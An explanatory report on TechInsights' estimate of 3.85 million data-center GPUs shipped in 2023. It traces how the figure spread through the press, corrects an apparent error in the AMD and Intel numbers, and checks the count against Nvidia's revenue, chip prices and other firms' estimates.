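# TechInsights' estimate that 3.85 million data-center GPUs shipped in 2023

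## What TechInsights reported and what is known of its method

In June 2024 the trade press reported an estimate by TechInsights, a firm that studies semiconductors and their markets, that 3.85 million data-center GPUs shipped in 2023 and that the chip designer Nvidia supplied 3.76 million of them, or 98%. Writers on AI hardware quote the estimate widely, but TechInsights has not published the study behind it, and other firms' counts for the same year are several times lower.

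### Data-center GPUs

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, but the design also suits the arithmetic of neural networks. A data-center GPU is one sold for servers rather than gaming computers or cars.

The term "data-center GPU" covers hardware of very different capability. In a guide for buyers, NVIDIA (2022) listed nine main models, from the H100 and A100 at the top to the small A2 and T4. The uses it gave included training neural networks, render farms, and virtual desktops, where a server does the graphics work for many office computers. By May 2024 NVIDIA's list was shorter but still ranged from H100 systems to the small L4.

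The flagship AI GPUs are the chips companies use to train and run large AI models. In 2023 these were the A100 and H100, along with the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. A flagship chip sits next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries data quickly between the two. Lower-end cards such as the T4, A2, A10 and L4 use GDDR, the ordinary memory of graphics cards. They do far less computing and cost far less, but each adds as much to a count of units as a flagship GPU does. Early in 2024 the trade site The Next Platform put the H100 at $30,000 and up, and expected prices for low-end devices to start at about $1,500.

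The same site thought that the cheaper cards made up most of Nvidia's data-center shipments, but that the HBM chips brought in most of the revenue. Its "wild guess" was that the HBM chips made up roughly a quarter of units in 2022 and would rise to a third by 2027. It had to guess because Nvidia does not publish how many of each model it ships.

Analysts therefore estimate shipments from revenue. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, starts with the GPU and server revenue in Nvidia's quarterly accounts, splits it between GPU models using executives' remarks on earnings calls, and divides each share by an estimated price. The price estimate alone adds a lot of uncertainty. For the H100 in 2023, Epoch AI allows a price from $27,000 to $35,000, and the same revenue corresponds to 30% more chips at the lower price than at the higher one.

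Nvidia made an exception to its silence in October 2025, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave totals for two generations of flagship chips: 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and 6 million of the newer Blackwell. News coverage, including TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025), gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million units. But Huang was counting dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside each package, and a Blackwell GPU contains two. Epoch AI therefore reads the figure as 3 million GPUs, and notes that both totals leave out China. Huang gave no breakdown by year, so the 2023 figure still has to be estimated.

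### The reported figures

Most readers learned of the TechInsights numbers from Agam Shah's June 2024 article in HPCwire, a trade publication on supercomputing. *NVIDIA's GPU shipment volume last year was exposed* (2024), by the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn, is the fullest retelling of that article and contains all the unit and revenue figures below.

| | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
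| All data-center GPUs shipped | 2.67 million | 3.85 million | +44% |
| Nvidia's data-center GPUs shipped | 2.64 million | 3.76 million | +42% |
| Nvidia's share of units | about 98% | 98% | little changed |
| Nvidia's data-center GPU revenue | $10.9 billion | $36.2 billion | +232% |
| Nvidia's share of revenue | not reported | 98% | |

The unit figures for 2022 in fact give Nvidia a share of nearly 99%, a difference too small to matter. Revenue more than tripled in 2023, while unit shipments grew by less than 50%. Average revenue that year was about $9,600 a unit.

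Coverage of the estimate often includes a second revenue figure, $60.9 billion, which follows the shipment count in both the trade magazine Data Center Dynamics and Morales's *Nvidia shipped 3.76M data center GPUs in 2023*, on the website Tom's Hardware. That figure is Nvidia's total revenue for its financial year, including gaming chips, so dividing it by 3.76 million would not give the average price of a data-center GPU.

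### From the study to the headlines

TechInsights seems to have released the underlying research in May 2024, in a report on every kind of data-center processor. It gave selected findings to the trade magazine CRN, whose article *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year* led with Google's rank and mentioned in passing that Nvidia had shipped 3.8 million data-center GPUs. On 30 May the Taiwanese paper Digitimes covered the same ranking in Liang and Ke's *Nvidia dominates AI-driven data center processor market, Google rises to third place*. Shah's HPCwire article followed in June with the more exact figure of 3.76 million, the comparison with 2022, and quotations from the TechInsights analyst James Sanders. No one says outright that CRN and HPCwire drew on the same report, but they very likely did, since their Nvidia counts agree after rounding and Sanders told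 both about Google's third place.

Other outlets quickly repeated the number, including Data Center Dynamics and Wallstreetcn (both on 12 June), Tom's Hardware, Wccftech and TweakTown. Most of them credit HPCwire and none reports a separate conversation with TechInsights, so citing several of them adds no evidence beyond HPCwire's one article about one study.

Some press coverage changed the meaning of the estimate. Zuhair's *NVIDIA's Data Center GPUs Shipments Reached Almost 4 Million in 2023*, for Wccftech, contrasted the figure with earlier revenue-based ones that were "merely estimates", implying that Nvidia's actual shipments were now known, although TechInsights' figure was also an estimate. TweakTown's *NVIDIA reportedly has 98% of the AI GPU market* described data-center GPUs as AI GPUs, which may lead readers to think that Nvidia's 3.76 million units were all H100s.

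### Scope and method

TechInsights has documented mostly its system of categories. It told CRN that the data-center processor market includes all CPUs (the general-purpose processors in any server), GPUs, FPGAs (chips that customers can reconfigure after purchase) and other processors "designed for data centers". The firm's public summaries divide the market in the same way. For 2024, TechInsights' *Narrative* put GPUs at 66% of revenue, CPUs at 17%, FPGAs at under 2% and ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits, which are designed for one kind of task) at 15%.

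The 3.85 million includes only GPUs. It leaves out Google's Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs, which do much the same work as flagship GPUs but are ASICs, and the Trainium and Inferentia chips that Amazon designs for its own cloud. TechInsights told CRN that Google shipped 2 million TPUs in 2023 and that all remaining makers of accelerators, the wider class that includes GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs, shipped 500,000 between them. Adding Nvidia's 3.8 million brings the total to 6.3 million. Nvidia's share of that total is 60%, compared with 98% of GPUs alone. According to TechSpot, TechInsights also concluded that Google had the largest installed base of AI accelerators in 2023.

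No public text lists the models counted, but strong evidence suggests that the count includes lower-end cards. Nvidia sells the T4, A2 and L4 as data-center GPUs, and they meet the definition that CRN reported. By Huang's totals, Nvidia took until October 2025 to ship 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China, so H100s can hardly have made up most of the 3.76 million units counted for 2023 alone. A100s and the China versions account for part of the difference, and lower-end cards most likely account for the rest.

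Even less is public about how TechInsights arrived at the number. *Google is the third-largest designer of data center processors as of 2023*, TechInsights' announcement of its finding about Google, gives no method. Its *Data-Center AI Chip Market 2023 Year-End and Q4 2023 Update* has a one-line description, and its *Datacenter Computing Processors Q2 2024* gives market totals and a forecast. The only procedure on record concerns Google's revenue. Google sells no TPUs, so TechInsights looked at how Google uses the chips and at the custom-chip revenue of Broadcom, which helps design them. It then applied a fair market price, as CRN reported.

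TechInsights could have estimated Nvidia's shipments by dividing revenue by prices, as Epoch AI does, or by counting the silicon wafers that go into the chips. It has wafer data: its *Data Center Processor and Interposer Wafer Demand* combines two of the firm's services and finds that demand for interposer wafers grew 51% in 2023, against 20% for processor wafers. It is unclear whether the firm used these data in its GPU count. The method matters because a count derived from Nvidia's revenue will agree with that revenue even if the prices used were wrong.

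TechInsights' *Data-Center AI Chip Market*, an update for the first quarter of 2024, valued the 2023 market for data-center AI chips at $17.7 billion, with 65% for Nvidia, 22% for Intel and 11% for AMD. Nvidia's share would be $11.5 billion, less than a third of the $36.2 billion in the HPCwire figures and closer to their number for 2022. A different definition of the market, such as one that included server CPUs that run AI models, might explain Intel's large share, but it is hard to think of one that would exclude two-thirds of Nvidia's GPU revenue in a year when it was selling the H100. TechInsights has not publicly reconciled these two incompatible accounts of 2023, so a figure attributed to the company could come from either.

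### The AMD and Intel figures

The coverage also contains an error. Wallstreetcn and Zuhair both report that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million of the 3.85 million data-center GPUs in 2023, which leaves 90,000 for AMD and Intel together. But both also report that AMD shipped about 500,000 and Intel 400,000. If those two figures were correct, the total would have been 4.66 million and Nvidia's share 81%.

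Nearly all the other evidence supports the smaller figure of 90,000. The 500,000 accelerators that TechInsights reported to CRN for the rest of the industry included those from AMD, Intel, Amazon and others, so AMD and Intel cannot have shipped 900,000 GPUs by themselves. Revenue also supports the smaller figure. If Nvidia's $36.2 billion was 98% of the market, its rivals took in about $740 million. That would average about $8,200 per unit for 90,000 units, but only about $820 for 900,000, a very low price for this class of hardware.

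AMD's statements fit this too. According to the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, AMD told investors to expect about $400 million in data-center GPU revenue in the fourth quarter of 2023, as its new MI300 chips began to sell. Zuhair reported in *AMD To Ship "Half a Million" Instinct MI300X AI Accelerators In 2024* that AMD was on track to ship half a million MI300X chips in 2024. AMD was forecasting more than $4 billion in data-center GPU revenue for that year. It could hardly have shipped as many GPUs in 2023, when its revenue from them was a fraction of that.

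The simplest explanation is an extra zero in both the AMD and Intel figures. Without it, AMD's 50,000 and Intel's 40,000 would add up to 90,000. Wallstreetcn also describes Intel as having "filled the remaining gap", which makes sense only if the two numbers complete the total. This is an inference, because no outlet prints those figures. The error probably began in HPCwire's article or in the data Shah received, because a Chinese news service and an English-language website both repeat it.

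TweakTown reports a third version, in which AMD and Intel together shipped 710,000 units. That figure also doesn't match the result of the same subtraction from the 3.85 million total, which TweakTown gives in the preceding sentence. There is no indication of where the figure came from.

The split between AMD and Intel is less certain than their combined total. PC Gamer's *How Intel caught up to AMD's graphics card sales* reports that Jon Peddie Research, a firm that counts graphics chips, had to remove more than 60,000 of Intel's Ponte Vecchio data-center GPUs from its count for one fourth quarter. That is far from 400,000 a year, but it is more than the 40,000 that the corrected figures would give Intel for all of 2023. The safer TechInsights number for Nvidia's rivals is therefore 90,000 for AMD and Intel together, give or take 10,000 for rounding.

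## Checking the number against Nvidia's revenue and prices

Nvidia's published revenue and the press-reported prices of its main chips allow a rough check of the TechInsights estimate. The estimate's revenue figure is easily consistent with them, but its unit count is consistent only if most of the units, probably more than two million, were cheap cards.

### Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia divides its data-center revenue into networking and compute. Compute revenue comes from GPUs and servers, plus a little software and cloud rental. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025) puts it at $38.95 billion for fiscal 2024. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* says this was 244% more than a year earlier, which implies about $11.3 billion for fiscal 2023. TechInsights' figures of $36.2 billion for 2023 and $10.9 billion for 2022 are 7% and 4% lower.

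The larger gap comes from the difference between Nvidia's fiscal year and the calendar year. Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named after the year in which it ends (Our World in Data, 2026). Fiscal 2024, which ran from 30 January 2023 to 28 January 2024, is therefore the closest match to calendar 2023. The four-week difference matters because Nvidia's sales were growing so fast. Its compute revenue rose from about $2.6 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2023 to $15.1 billion in the same quarter a year later. If January brought in a third of each quarter's revenue, moving to the calendar year removes $5.0 billion and adds $0.9 billion. That leaves about $34.8 billion for 2023, and TechInsights' figure is 4% higher.

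Another analyst firm, Omdia, estimated Nvidia's data-center GPU business at $34 billion in 2023, as T0@st reported in *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Business Predicted to Generate $87 Billion in 2024*. A figure for GPUs alone should be slightly below compute revenue, which also includes software, cloud services and the other parts of the servers Nvidia sells. If the right number were $33 billion, TechInsights' figure would be about 10% too high, which is not enough to change anything below.

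In a conflicting account of 2023, TechInsights credited Nvidia with only $11.5 billion, which is very close to the compute revenue Nvidia reported for fiscal 2023, the year that ended in January 2023. TechInsights may have used the wrong fiscal year, though nothing public confirms it.

Since TechInsights may simply have taken the revenue from Nvidia's accounts, the real test of the unit count is prices.

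### The average price and the reported prices

TechInsights' figures for 2022 imply average revenue of about $4,100 a unit, against the $9,600 for 2023.

Both averages are below the price of any flagship AI GPU. In early 2023, Tom's Hardware put the price of the A100, the cheaper of the two main models, at $10,000 and up. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a range of $10,000 to $15,000. The low end comes from press reports of about $10,000 for a single A100 or A800, and the high end allows for the extra revenue Nvidia earns when it sells GPUs inside complete servers.

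H100 prices are higher and more scattered, partly because some reports quote the GPU alone and others a share of a server or a reseller's price:

| Source of the price | H100 price in 2023 |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, for the GPUs inside an eight-GPU server (May) | about $24,000 |
| The investment bank Raymond James (August) | $25,000 to $30,000 |
| TechRadar, for a single unit (early in the year) | $32,000 |
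| Epoch AI's range for the year | $27,000 to $35,000 |
| Retail prices | $25,000 to $40,000 |

The Raymond James and retail prices come from The Decoder's *Nvidia's H100 GPU sells like hot cakes with high profit margins* (2023), and the $32,000 from TechRadar's *Meet the Nvidia GPU that makes ChatGPT come alive*. Epoch AI found no other report of an H100 at $24,000 in mid-2023, so that price may have been available only to buyers of the eight-GPU bundle. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion in revenue, or $25,000 each. Both of his figures are round numbers, and they cover three years in which prices fell.

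At $25,000 each, $36.2 billion pays for 1.45 million GPUs, well under half of the 3.76 million. At $10,000, the lowest reported A100 price, it pays for 3.62 million, which is close to the count, but Nvidia also sold many H100s. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia said in commentary on its results that H100 revenue was well above A100 revenue by January 2023, and by September A100 sales were falling. The 3.76 million must therefore either include many much cheaper units or be too high.

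### What the cheaper cards cost

Nvidia had plenty of cheaper data-center GPUs to sell. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists 102 models across two decades. Those from the generations just before and during 2023 include the T4 (whose chip design dates from 2018), the A2, A10, A16 and A40 (2020), and the L4 and L40 (2022).

The smallest of these are modest devices compared with an H100, which can draw 700 watts. The T4 draws 70 watts, and Nvidia markets it for running trained models and for graphics. The A2 draws 40 to 60 watts, and Nvidia calls it an entry-level card. Nvidia sells the L4 for video, AI, graphics and virtual desktops. Cards like these fit into ordinary servers, so a company can add them to machines it already owns.

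Prices for the L4, T4, A2 and A10 are harder to establish than H100 prices, because few journalists have had a reason to write about these cards. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA L4 GPU* (2026), a guide from a firm that rents out GPUs, gives $2,000 to $3,000 for an L4. *GPU Performance & Cost Matrix* (2026), an unsigned web page, lists about $2,500 for the L4 and $2,000 for the T4. Reliable purchase prices for the A2 and A10 are even harder to find. The A2 presumably cost less than the L4, since it is a smaller card from an older generation.

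These sources are weak, and their prices are from 2026 and for a single card. Nvidia gets less than that, because distributors take a margin and cloud companies get discounts for ordering in bulk. An average of $2,500 is a reasonable starting point for 2023, but the true figure could easily be lower. A large share of L40s, which are bigger cards, would raise the average.

### Splitting the total between flagship GPUs and cheaper cards

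With one average price for flagship GPUs and another for lower-end cards, the reported totals determine how many there were of each. Let F be the number of flagship GPUs and L the number of lower-end cards, with pF and pL as their average prices:

F + L = 3.76 million

pF × F + pL × L = $36.2 billion

Substituting L = 3.76 million − F into the second equation gives

F = ($36.2 billion − pL × 3.76 million) ÷ (pF − pL)

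The numerator is Nvidia's revenue minus what it would have earned if every unit had sold at the low price. The denominator is the difference in price between a flagship GPU and a low-priced one. With pF at $25,000 and pL at $2,500, the numerator is $26.8 billion and the denominator is $22,500, so F is about 1.2 million and L is about 2.6 million.

Neither price is certain, so the table below shows how the results change with different prices. Each cell gives flagship GPUs first and lower-end cards second, in millions.

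| Average price of a lower-end card | Flagship GPU at $20,000 | Flagship GPU at $25,000 | Flagship GPU at $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 1.65 and 2.11 | 1.30 and 2.46 | 1.07 and 2.69 |
| $2,500 | 1.53 and 2.23 | 1.19 and 2.57 | 0.97 and 2.79 |
| $4,000 | 1.32 and 2.44 | 1.01 and 2.75 | 0.81 and 2.95 |

Lower-end cards outnumber flagship GPUs in every cell, with 56% to 78% of all units.

The three flagship prices correspond to different mixes of A100s and H100s. Suppose an A100 or A800 brought in $12,500 and an H100 or H800 $30,000. An average of $30,000 then means no A100s were sold. An average of $25,000 means A100s made up 29% of flagship units and 14% of flagship revenue, and an average of $20,000 means they made up 57% of units and 36% of revenue. The A100 share at $20,000 looks too high, because H100 revenue was already well ahead when the year began and most of the year's growth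 came late. The two right-hand columns are more realistic, and they give between 0.8 and 1.3 million flagship GPUs.

The growth from 2022 to 2023 is consistent with this. Nvidia's units rose by 1.12 million and its GPU revenue by $25.3 billion, or about $22,600 per additional unit. That is close to what we would expect if sales of cheap cards had stayed roughly level and nearly all the growth had come from flagship GPUs. At the end of the fiscal year, Nvidia similarly attributed its data-center growth to shipments of Hopper GPUs, along with networking equipment.

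### Many cheap cards, or too high a count

At $2,500 each, 2.6 million of the cheap cards would have brought Nvidia about $6.4 billion in 2023, or 18% of its GPU revenue. The weak point is that a business that large would probably have attracted more notice.

For simplicity, Epoch AI counts sales of Nvidia's lower-end data-center GPUs as zero, though it concedes that the L40, the main card it leaves out, may have had a small share of sales. It cites only one number, an analyst's forecast that the L40 would bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023. The L40S, an upgraded version, came too late to add much. TrendForce reported that Nvidia was only starting to ship it in the quarter that ended in October, when Hopper systems drove most of the growth.

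Suppose that all lower-end cards together earned $2.5 billion, the middle of the L40 forecast. The other $33.7 billion would then have come from 1.35 million flagship GPUs at $25,000 each. That leaves 2.4 million of Nvidia's estimated 3.76 million units, which would have sold for only about $1,000 each, half the price of a T4. If the lower-end cards instead sold for $2,500 each, Nvidia shipped only a million of them and about 2.35 million GPUs in total.

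The 2022 figures are even harder to explain. The H100 had barely begun to ship, so the A100 was the flagship that year. At $12,500 for an A100 and $2,500 for a lower-end card, TechInsights' totals imply 0.4 million A100s and 2.2 million lower-end cards, with the lower-end cards earning half of the revenue. But Epoch AI says the A100 dominated Nvidia's sales until late that year. For A100s to have earned even 80% of the revenue, the lower-end cards would again have to average only about $1,100. So in both years, TechInsights' count seems to fit the revenue only if Nvidia's lower-end business was bigger than other analysts assume or its prices were lower than the published ones.

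Some evidence points the other way. Using Nvidia's accounts, Epoch AI estimated Hopper revenue through October 2025 at about $126 billion, compared with Huang's $100 billion. Its possible explanations for the gap include rounding, server parts and L40 sales, though it finds it hard to believe that L40s alone brought in close to $20 billion. But the gap is easily large enough to include $6.4 billion of cheap cards in 2023. Supply reports also leave room for these cards. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that the chipmaker TSMC would deliver 550,000 H100s to Nvidia that year, which The Decoder valued at $13.75 to 22 billion. On those numbers, at least $14 billion of TechInsights' revenue figure came from other products, though A100s and the China versions probably accounted for much of it.

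Nvidia's silence about the cheap cards is weak evidence of how many it sold. Executives on earnings calls explain why revenue changed from one quarter to the next, so they would not mention steady sales of T4s and A10s.

TechInsights probably did count a great many cheap cards, at an average price below $2,500, and may also have counted too many. It is impossible to say which matters more without its list of models and prices. But nearly all the doubt about the 3.76 million concerns the cheap cards, and the number of flagship GPUs changes little either way. At $25,000 per flagship GPU, Nvidia sold 1.2 million of them if the count is right and the cheap cards cost $2,500 each, 1.35 million if the cheap cards brought in only $2.5 billion, and 1.45 million if it sold no cheap cards.

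### Boards with several GPUs

The count could also be high if TechInsights counts individual GPUs rather than cards, since some data-center cards carry more than one. The A16, which Nvidia sells for virtual desktops, has four GPUs, so selling one card would add four units to the count instead of one, for the same revenue.

Researchers do not all count multi-chip boards the same way. Several older Nvidia boards, such as the K80 and M60, also combine chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues count each board as one GPU. TechInsights has not said how it counts them.

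Counting every chip, rather than every board, would help explain the very low prices that the totals seem to require. If a four-GPU A16 sold for $4,000, for example, each GPU would bring in only $1,000. But the A16 is a specialized product and is unlikely to account for the whole discrepancy. Counting chips adds three units per A16, so closing the gap between 2.35 million and 3.76 million would take about 470,000 A16s in one year, nearly half of the million lower-end cards in that scenario.

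The flagship A100s in most large servers come in assemblies of four or eight, according to the server-hardware site ServeTheHome, and Nvidia does not sell them singly. If TechInsights had counted each assembly as one unit, flagship products would be only a small part of the 3.76 million, and Nvidia would have had to ship about 3.6 million cheap cards. That is even harder to believe than 2.6 million, so TechInsights almost certainly counted each GPU in these assemblies separately.

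## Comparing the number with other estimates for 2023

Other public counts for 2023 are far below 3.85 million, mainly because most of them cover only flagship AI GPUs. Those counts range from 1.3 to 1.5 million, close to what Nvidia's revenue and prices imply. Two broader measures, of AI servers worldwide and of accelerator cards in China, suggest that Nvidia also sold many cheaper cards, as it must have if TechInsights' total is correct.

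Epoch AI and Omdia count flagship GPUs. Omdia's third-quarter estimate appeared in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. Jon Peddie Research's *GPU-Computing Market Report* counts add-in boards, which carry one or more GPUs. TrendForce's *Changes in the Landscape of the AI Chip Market* (2023) counts AI servers. The market-research firm IDC counts accelerator cards sold in China, and Zhitongcaijing's *IDC* (2024) reports the firm's figures.

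| Source | Published | What it counts | Period | Units | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechInsights | May–June 2024 | Nvidia data-center GPUs, probably of every kind | 2023 | 3.76 million | Not public |
| Epoch AI | January 2026 | Nvidia flagship GPUs | 2023 | 1.29 million | Revenue divided by price |
| Omdia, in Tom's Hardware | September 2023 | H100s | Second quarter of 2023 | Over 300,000 | Not public |
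| Omdia, in Tom's Hardware | November 2023 | H100s and A100s | Third quarter of 2023 | Nearly 500,000 | Not public |
| Jon Peddie Research | About April 2023 | Data-center add-in boards, all makers | 2022 and 2023 | 272,000 and 230,000 | Revenue, product classes, server shipments and experience |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | October 2025 | Hopper GPUs outside China | 2022 to October 2025 | 4 million | Company disclosure |
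| TrendForce | December 2023 | AI servers, all makers | 2023 | 1.18 million servers | Not public |
| IDC, in Zhitongcaijing | April 2024 | Accelerator cards in China, all makers | 2023 | Nearly 1.4 million | Not public |

### Counts of flagship GPUs

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2023 add up to about 889,000 H100s, 193,000 A100s, 116,000 H800s and 93,000 A800s, for a total of 1.29 million GPUs. Epoch AI gives a range for each model in each quarter, and the low ends add up to 1.06 million and the high ends to 1.57 million. The total would reach either end only if every estimate were wrong in the same direction.

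Epoch AI leaves out lower-end cards, which can account for the remaining 2.5 million or so of TechInsights' Nvidia units. Its count is not independent evidence for the flagship numbers worked out above, because both come from dividing the same revenue by similar prices. If cheaper cards earned Nvidia $6.4 billion, Epoch AI's flagship count is about 200,000 too high.

The same dataset has 3.8 million flagship GPUs for 2024, when Nvidia's compute revenue was more than two and a half times its 2023 level. If TechInsights' 3.76 million were flagship GPUs, Nvidia would have shipped roughly as many of them in 2023 as in 2024.

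The 3.76 million can't all be H100s either. If they were, Huang's total of 4 million Hopper GPUs by October 2025 would leave only 240,000 for 2022, 2024 and most of 2025 combined, yet Hopper was still Nvidia's main product throughout 2024. Huang left out the H800s sold in China, but there were too few of them to change this conclusion. Epoch AI's model gives a total of 4.3 million H100s and H200s (an upgraded H100) for the same period, with 21% of them in 2023. Applying that share to Huang's 4 million gives about 830,000 for 2023.

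Omdia's counts are higher than Epoch AI's. Its best-known estimate is that Nvidia shipped "900 tons" of H100s in the second quarter of 2023. Omdia calculated that weight from its estimate of over 300,000 GPUs, not from freight records, using an average of just over 3 kilograms per GPU. Tom's Hardware thought 1.84 kilograms more likely, which would lower the tonnage but not the number of GPUs.

Epoch AI estimates only 183,000 H100s and H800s for that quarter. The two figures may cover different months, which would explain part of the gap. Tom's Hardware says Omdia's figure is for the calendar quarter, but compares it with Nvidia's revenue for a fiscal quarter that ran from May to July. Shifting Epoch AI's count a month later, to cover May to July, raises it to about 230,000. Price probably explains much of the rest. At $30,700 each, the middle of Epoch AI's range for 2023, Omdia's 300,000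 H100s would have cost $9.2 billion. Nvidia's whole data-center revenue in the fiscal quarter was $10.3 billion, and nearly a fifth of that was normally networking. So Omdia either assumed a lower price or counted too many GPUs. A lower price is quite possible, since TrendForce's memory-chip website, DRAMeXchange, reported that the price of an H100 could vary by nearly $5,000 with the size of the order.

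Omdia estimated a combined total of nearly 500,000 H100s and A100s for the third quarter and expected more than 500,000 in the fourth. Epoch AI's data has 400,000 flagship GPUs for the third quarter. Tom's Hardware described all of Omdia's third-quarter GPUs as H100s in its headline. APH Networks' *Nvidia Reportedly Sold 500,000 H100 AI GPUs in Q3 Alone* quotes a passage from ExtremeTech that does the same.

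Omdia also estimated that Meta and Microsoft each bought 150,000 H100s, and that Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent each bought 50,000. ExtremeTech took these to be purchases in the third quarter alone, while Tom's Hardware gives no period. The figures are more likely to cover all of 2023, because the six companies' total of 500,000 would have used up the quarter's entire supply of H100s and A100s, leaving none for smaller cloud companies or for server makers such as Dell. For the full year, 500,000 is about half of the H100s and H800s in Epoch AI's data, which fits Omdia's remark that most server GPUs were going to the largest cloud companies.

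Omdia's public counts leave out all of the first quarter and the A100s from the second. Filling those gaps with Epoch AI's estimates gives about 1.5 million flagship GPUs for the year. Omdia's estimate of Nvidia's GPU revenue, $34 billion, is close to TechInsights' figure, but it implies about $22,000 per GPU, compared with $9,600 for TechInsights. The most likely reason is that Omdia's unit counts cover only the A100 and H100, though Omdia may also believe that Nvidia sold fewer of its cheaper cards.

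### Why Jon Peddie Research's numbers are so low

Jon Peddie Research's figure of 230,000 boards for 2023 is about a seventeenth of TechInsights' total. The product page with this figure has no date, but the firm's website lists it among news items from March and April 2023. The figure was therefore a forecast from before most of that year's growth in AI spending. The firm expected shipments to fall from 272,000 in 2022 because that year's total included large numbers of boards that Intel made for the Aurora supercomputer and AMD made for Frontier.

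The forecast was soon out of date. A user of the hardware forum Beyond3D, Deleted member 2197, in *Nvidia shows signs in [2023]*, posted a later chart from the firm that showed Nvidia shipping more than 300,000 compute GPUs in the second quarter of 2023 alone. Compute GPUs are the firm's term for data-center GPUs that do calculations rather than graphics. Intel and AMD shipped between 10,000 and 20,000.

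Bad timing cannot explain the figure for 2022, because the firm published it after the year had ended. The firm had to remove at least 60,000 Ponte Vecchio GPUs from another count. These were Intel's boards for Aurora, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Adjustment to Q422 JPR dGPU Market Report*. If the 272,000 includes them, at most 212,000 boards remain for Nvidia and AMD. Even if Nvidia had made all of those, its GPU revenue of $10.9 billion would come to $51,000 a board, about four times the price of an A100. The firm may have counted an assembly of four A100s as a single board, but it has not published its rules for such assemblies, and the estimate may be too low.

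The firm also publishes much larger numbers in its quarterly reports on PC graphics chips. These counted 70 million units in the first quarter of 2024, including the basic graphics built into ordinary processors. Because the reports track the PC market, they long left out compute GPUs. The report for late 2022 accidentally included Ponte Vecchio, an Intel data-center GPU. PC Gamer explained that the firm had estimated Intel's graphics card shipments from their average selling price, but Intel's figures included its expensive data-center products. The error made Intel appear level with AMD at 9% of the market for separate graphics chips, and the correction lowered Intel's share to 6%. An analyst who works from revenue and prices has to know exactly which products the revenue covers, and TechInsights may have faced the same difficulty.

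The firm's paid reports have included compute GPUs since the first quarter of 2024, with data back to 2021. Dow announced that first-quarter edition in *Quarterly GPU shipments were down -10%, has seasonality returned?* and quoted the president's forecast that Nvidia would ship "well over 2 million data center GPUs in 2024". The phrase is loose, but it would be a strange forecast from someone who thought Nvidia had shipped 3.76 million the year before and whose own data showed data-center GPUs up 63% in a single quarter. The firm was most likely leaving out the cheaper cards.

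### Evidence for a large number of cheaper cards

In May 2023, TrendForce forecast that shipments of servers with A100s and H100s would grow by 50% (TrendForce, 2023), but it seems never to have published a count of high-end GPUs for that year. Its server count can still serve as a rough check on TechInsights' estimate.

TrendForce estimated that companies shipped 1.18 million AI servers in 2023. It also estimated, as DRAMeXchange reported, that 60% to 70% of AI servers had Nvidia GPUs, with four to eight GPUs in a typical cloud server and two to four in an edge server, a smaller machine close to its users. At 65%, about 770,000 servers had Nvidia GPUs. TechInsights' estimate of 3.76 million Nvidia GPUs would be 4.9 per server, which is within TrendForce's range. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.29 million would be only 1.7 per server, which is below the range even for edge servers.

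Most of those servers cannot have held flagship GPUs. Nvidia's $36.2 billion comes to about $47,000 per server, whereas SemiAnalysis put the GPUs in an eight-GPU H100 server at $195,000. TrendForce's numbers therefore fit a market with a minority of very expensive servers and many cheap ones. However, TrendForce has not published a precise definition of an AI server, and if its count is too high, the comparison is weak evidence.

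IDC's figures for China are better evidence because IDC counts cards directly. Zhitongcaijing reports nearly 1.4 million accelerator cards in 2023, of which 85% were GPUs and just over 200,000 came from Chinese brands. That leaves about 1.2 million foreign cards, presumably almost all from Nvidia. Epoch AI's figure for A800s and H800s that year is only 209,000, so about a million of the foreign cards must have been other models.

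IDC's revenue figures also point to cheap cards. IDC valued China's GPU server market at $8.7 billion, or about $7,300 for each of the 1.19 million GPU cards, including the rest of the server. At Epoch AI's prices, the A800s and H800s alone cost $4.6 billion. That leaves $4.1 billion for nearly a million other cards and all of the server hardware, or about $4,200 a card. That would cover a T4 or an L4 and its share of a server, but not an A100.

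Inference accounted for 67% of the cards in China. Omdia attributed 40% of Nvidia's data-center GPU revenue to inference in 2023, according to T0@st. The figures cover different markets, and companies also use flagship GPUs for inference, but a large number of cheap inference cards would produce this kind of difference.

IDC's later data show a similar gap. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), a Reuters story published in Khaleej Times, reports IDC's count of about 4 million accelerator cards in China in 2025, 2.2 million of them from Nvidia. Epoch AI counts only 533,000 H20s for that year. The H20 is the only Nvidia model in its data that was made for China at the time.

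All this makes TechInsights' total easier to believe. Judging by Nvidia's prices alone, the company could have shipped only about a million lower-end cards worldwide in 2023. If IDC is right, China alone bought about that many, and the rest of the world surely bought some too. The main doubt is whether IDC and TechInsights count the same products, which no public information settles. For example, some companies put gaming cards into servers, and IDC might include those while TechInsights would not.

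### Market shares

Nvidia's reported market share varies even more than the unit counts. TechPowerUp reported that TrendForce put it at about 80% of server GPUs in early 2023, well below TechInsights' 98%. Other figures are as low as 56%.

| Nvidia's share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | Data-center GPUs shipped in 2023, and revenue from them | TechInsights |
| 85% | Computing power of Nvidia's flagship GPUs and Google's TPUs shipped in 2023 | Calculated from Epoch AI |
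| About 80% | Server GPUs for AI, early 2023 | TrendForce, in TechPowerUp |
| 65% | A $17.7 billion market for data-center AI chips in 2023 | TechInsights |
| 60% to 70% | AI servers in 2023 | TrendForce, in DRAMeXchange |
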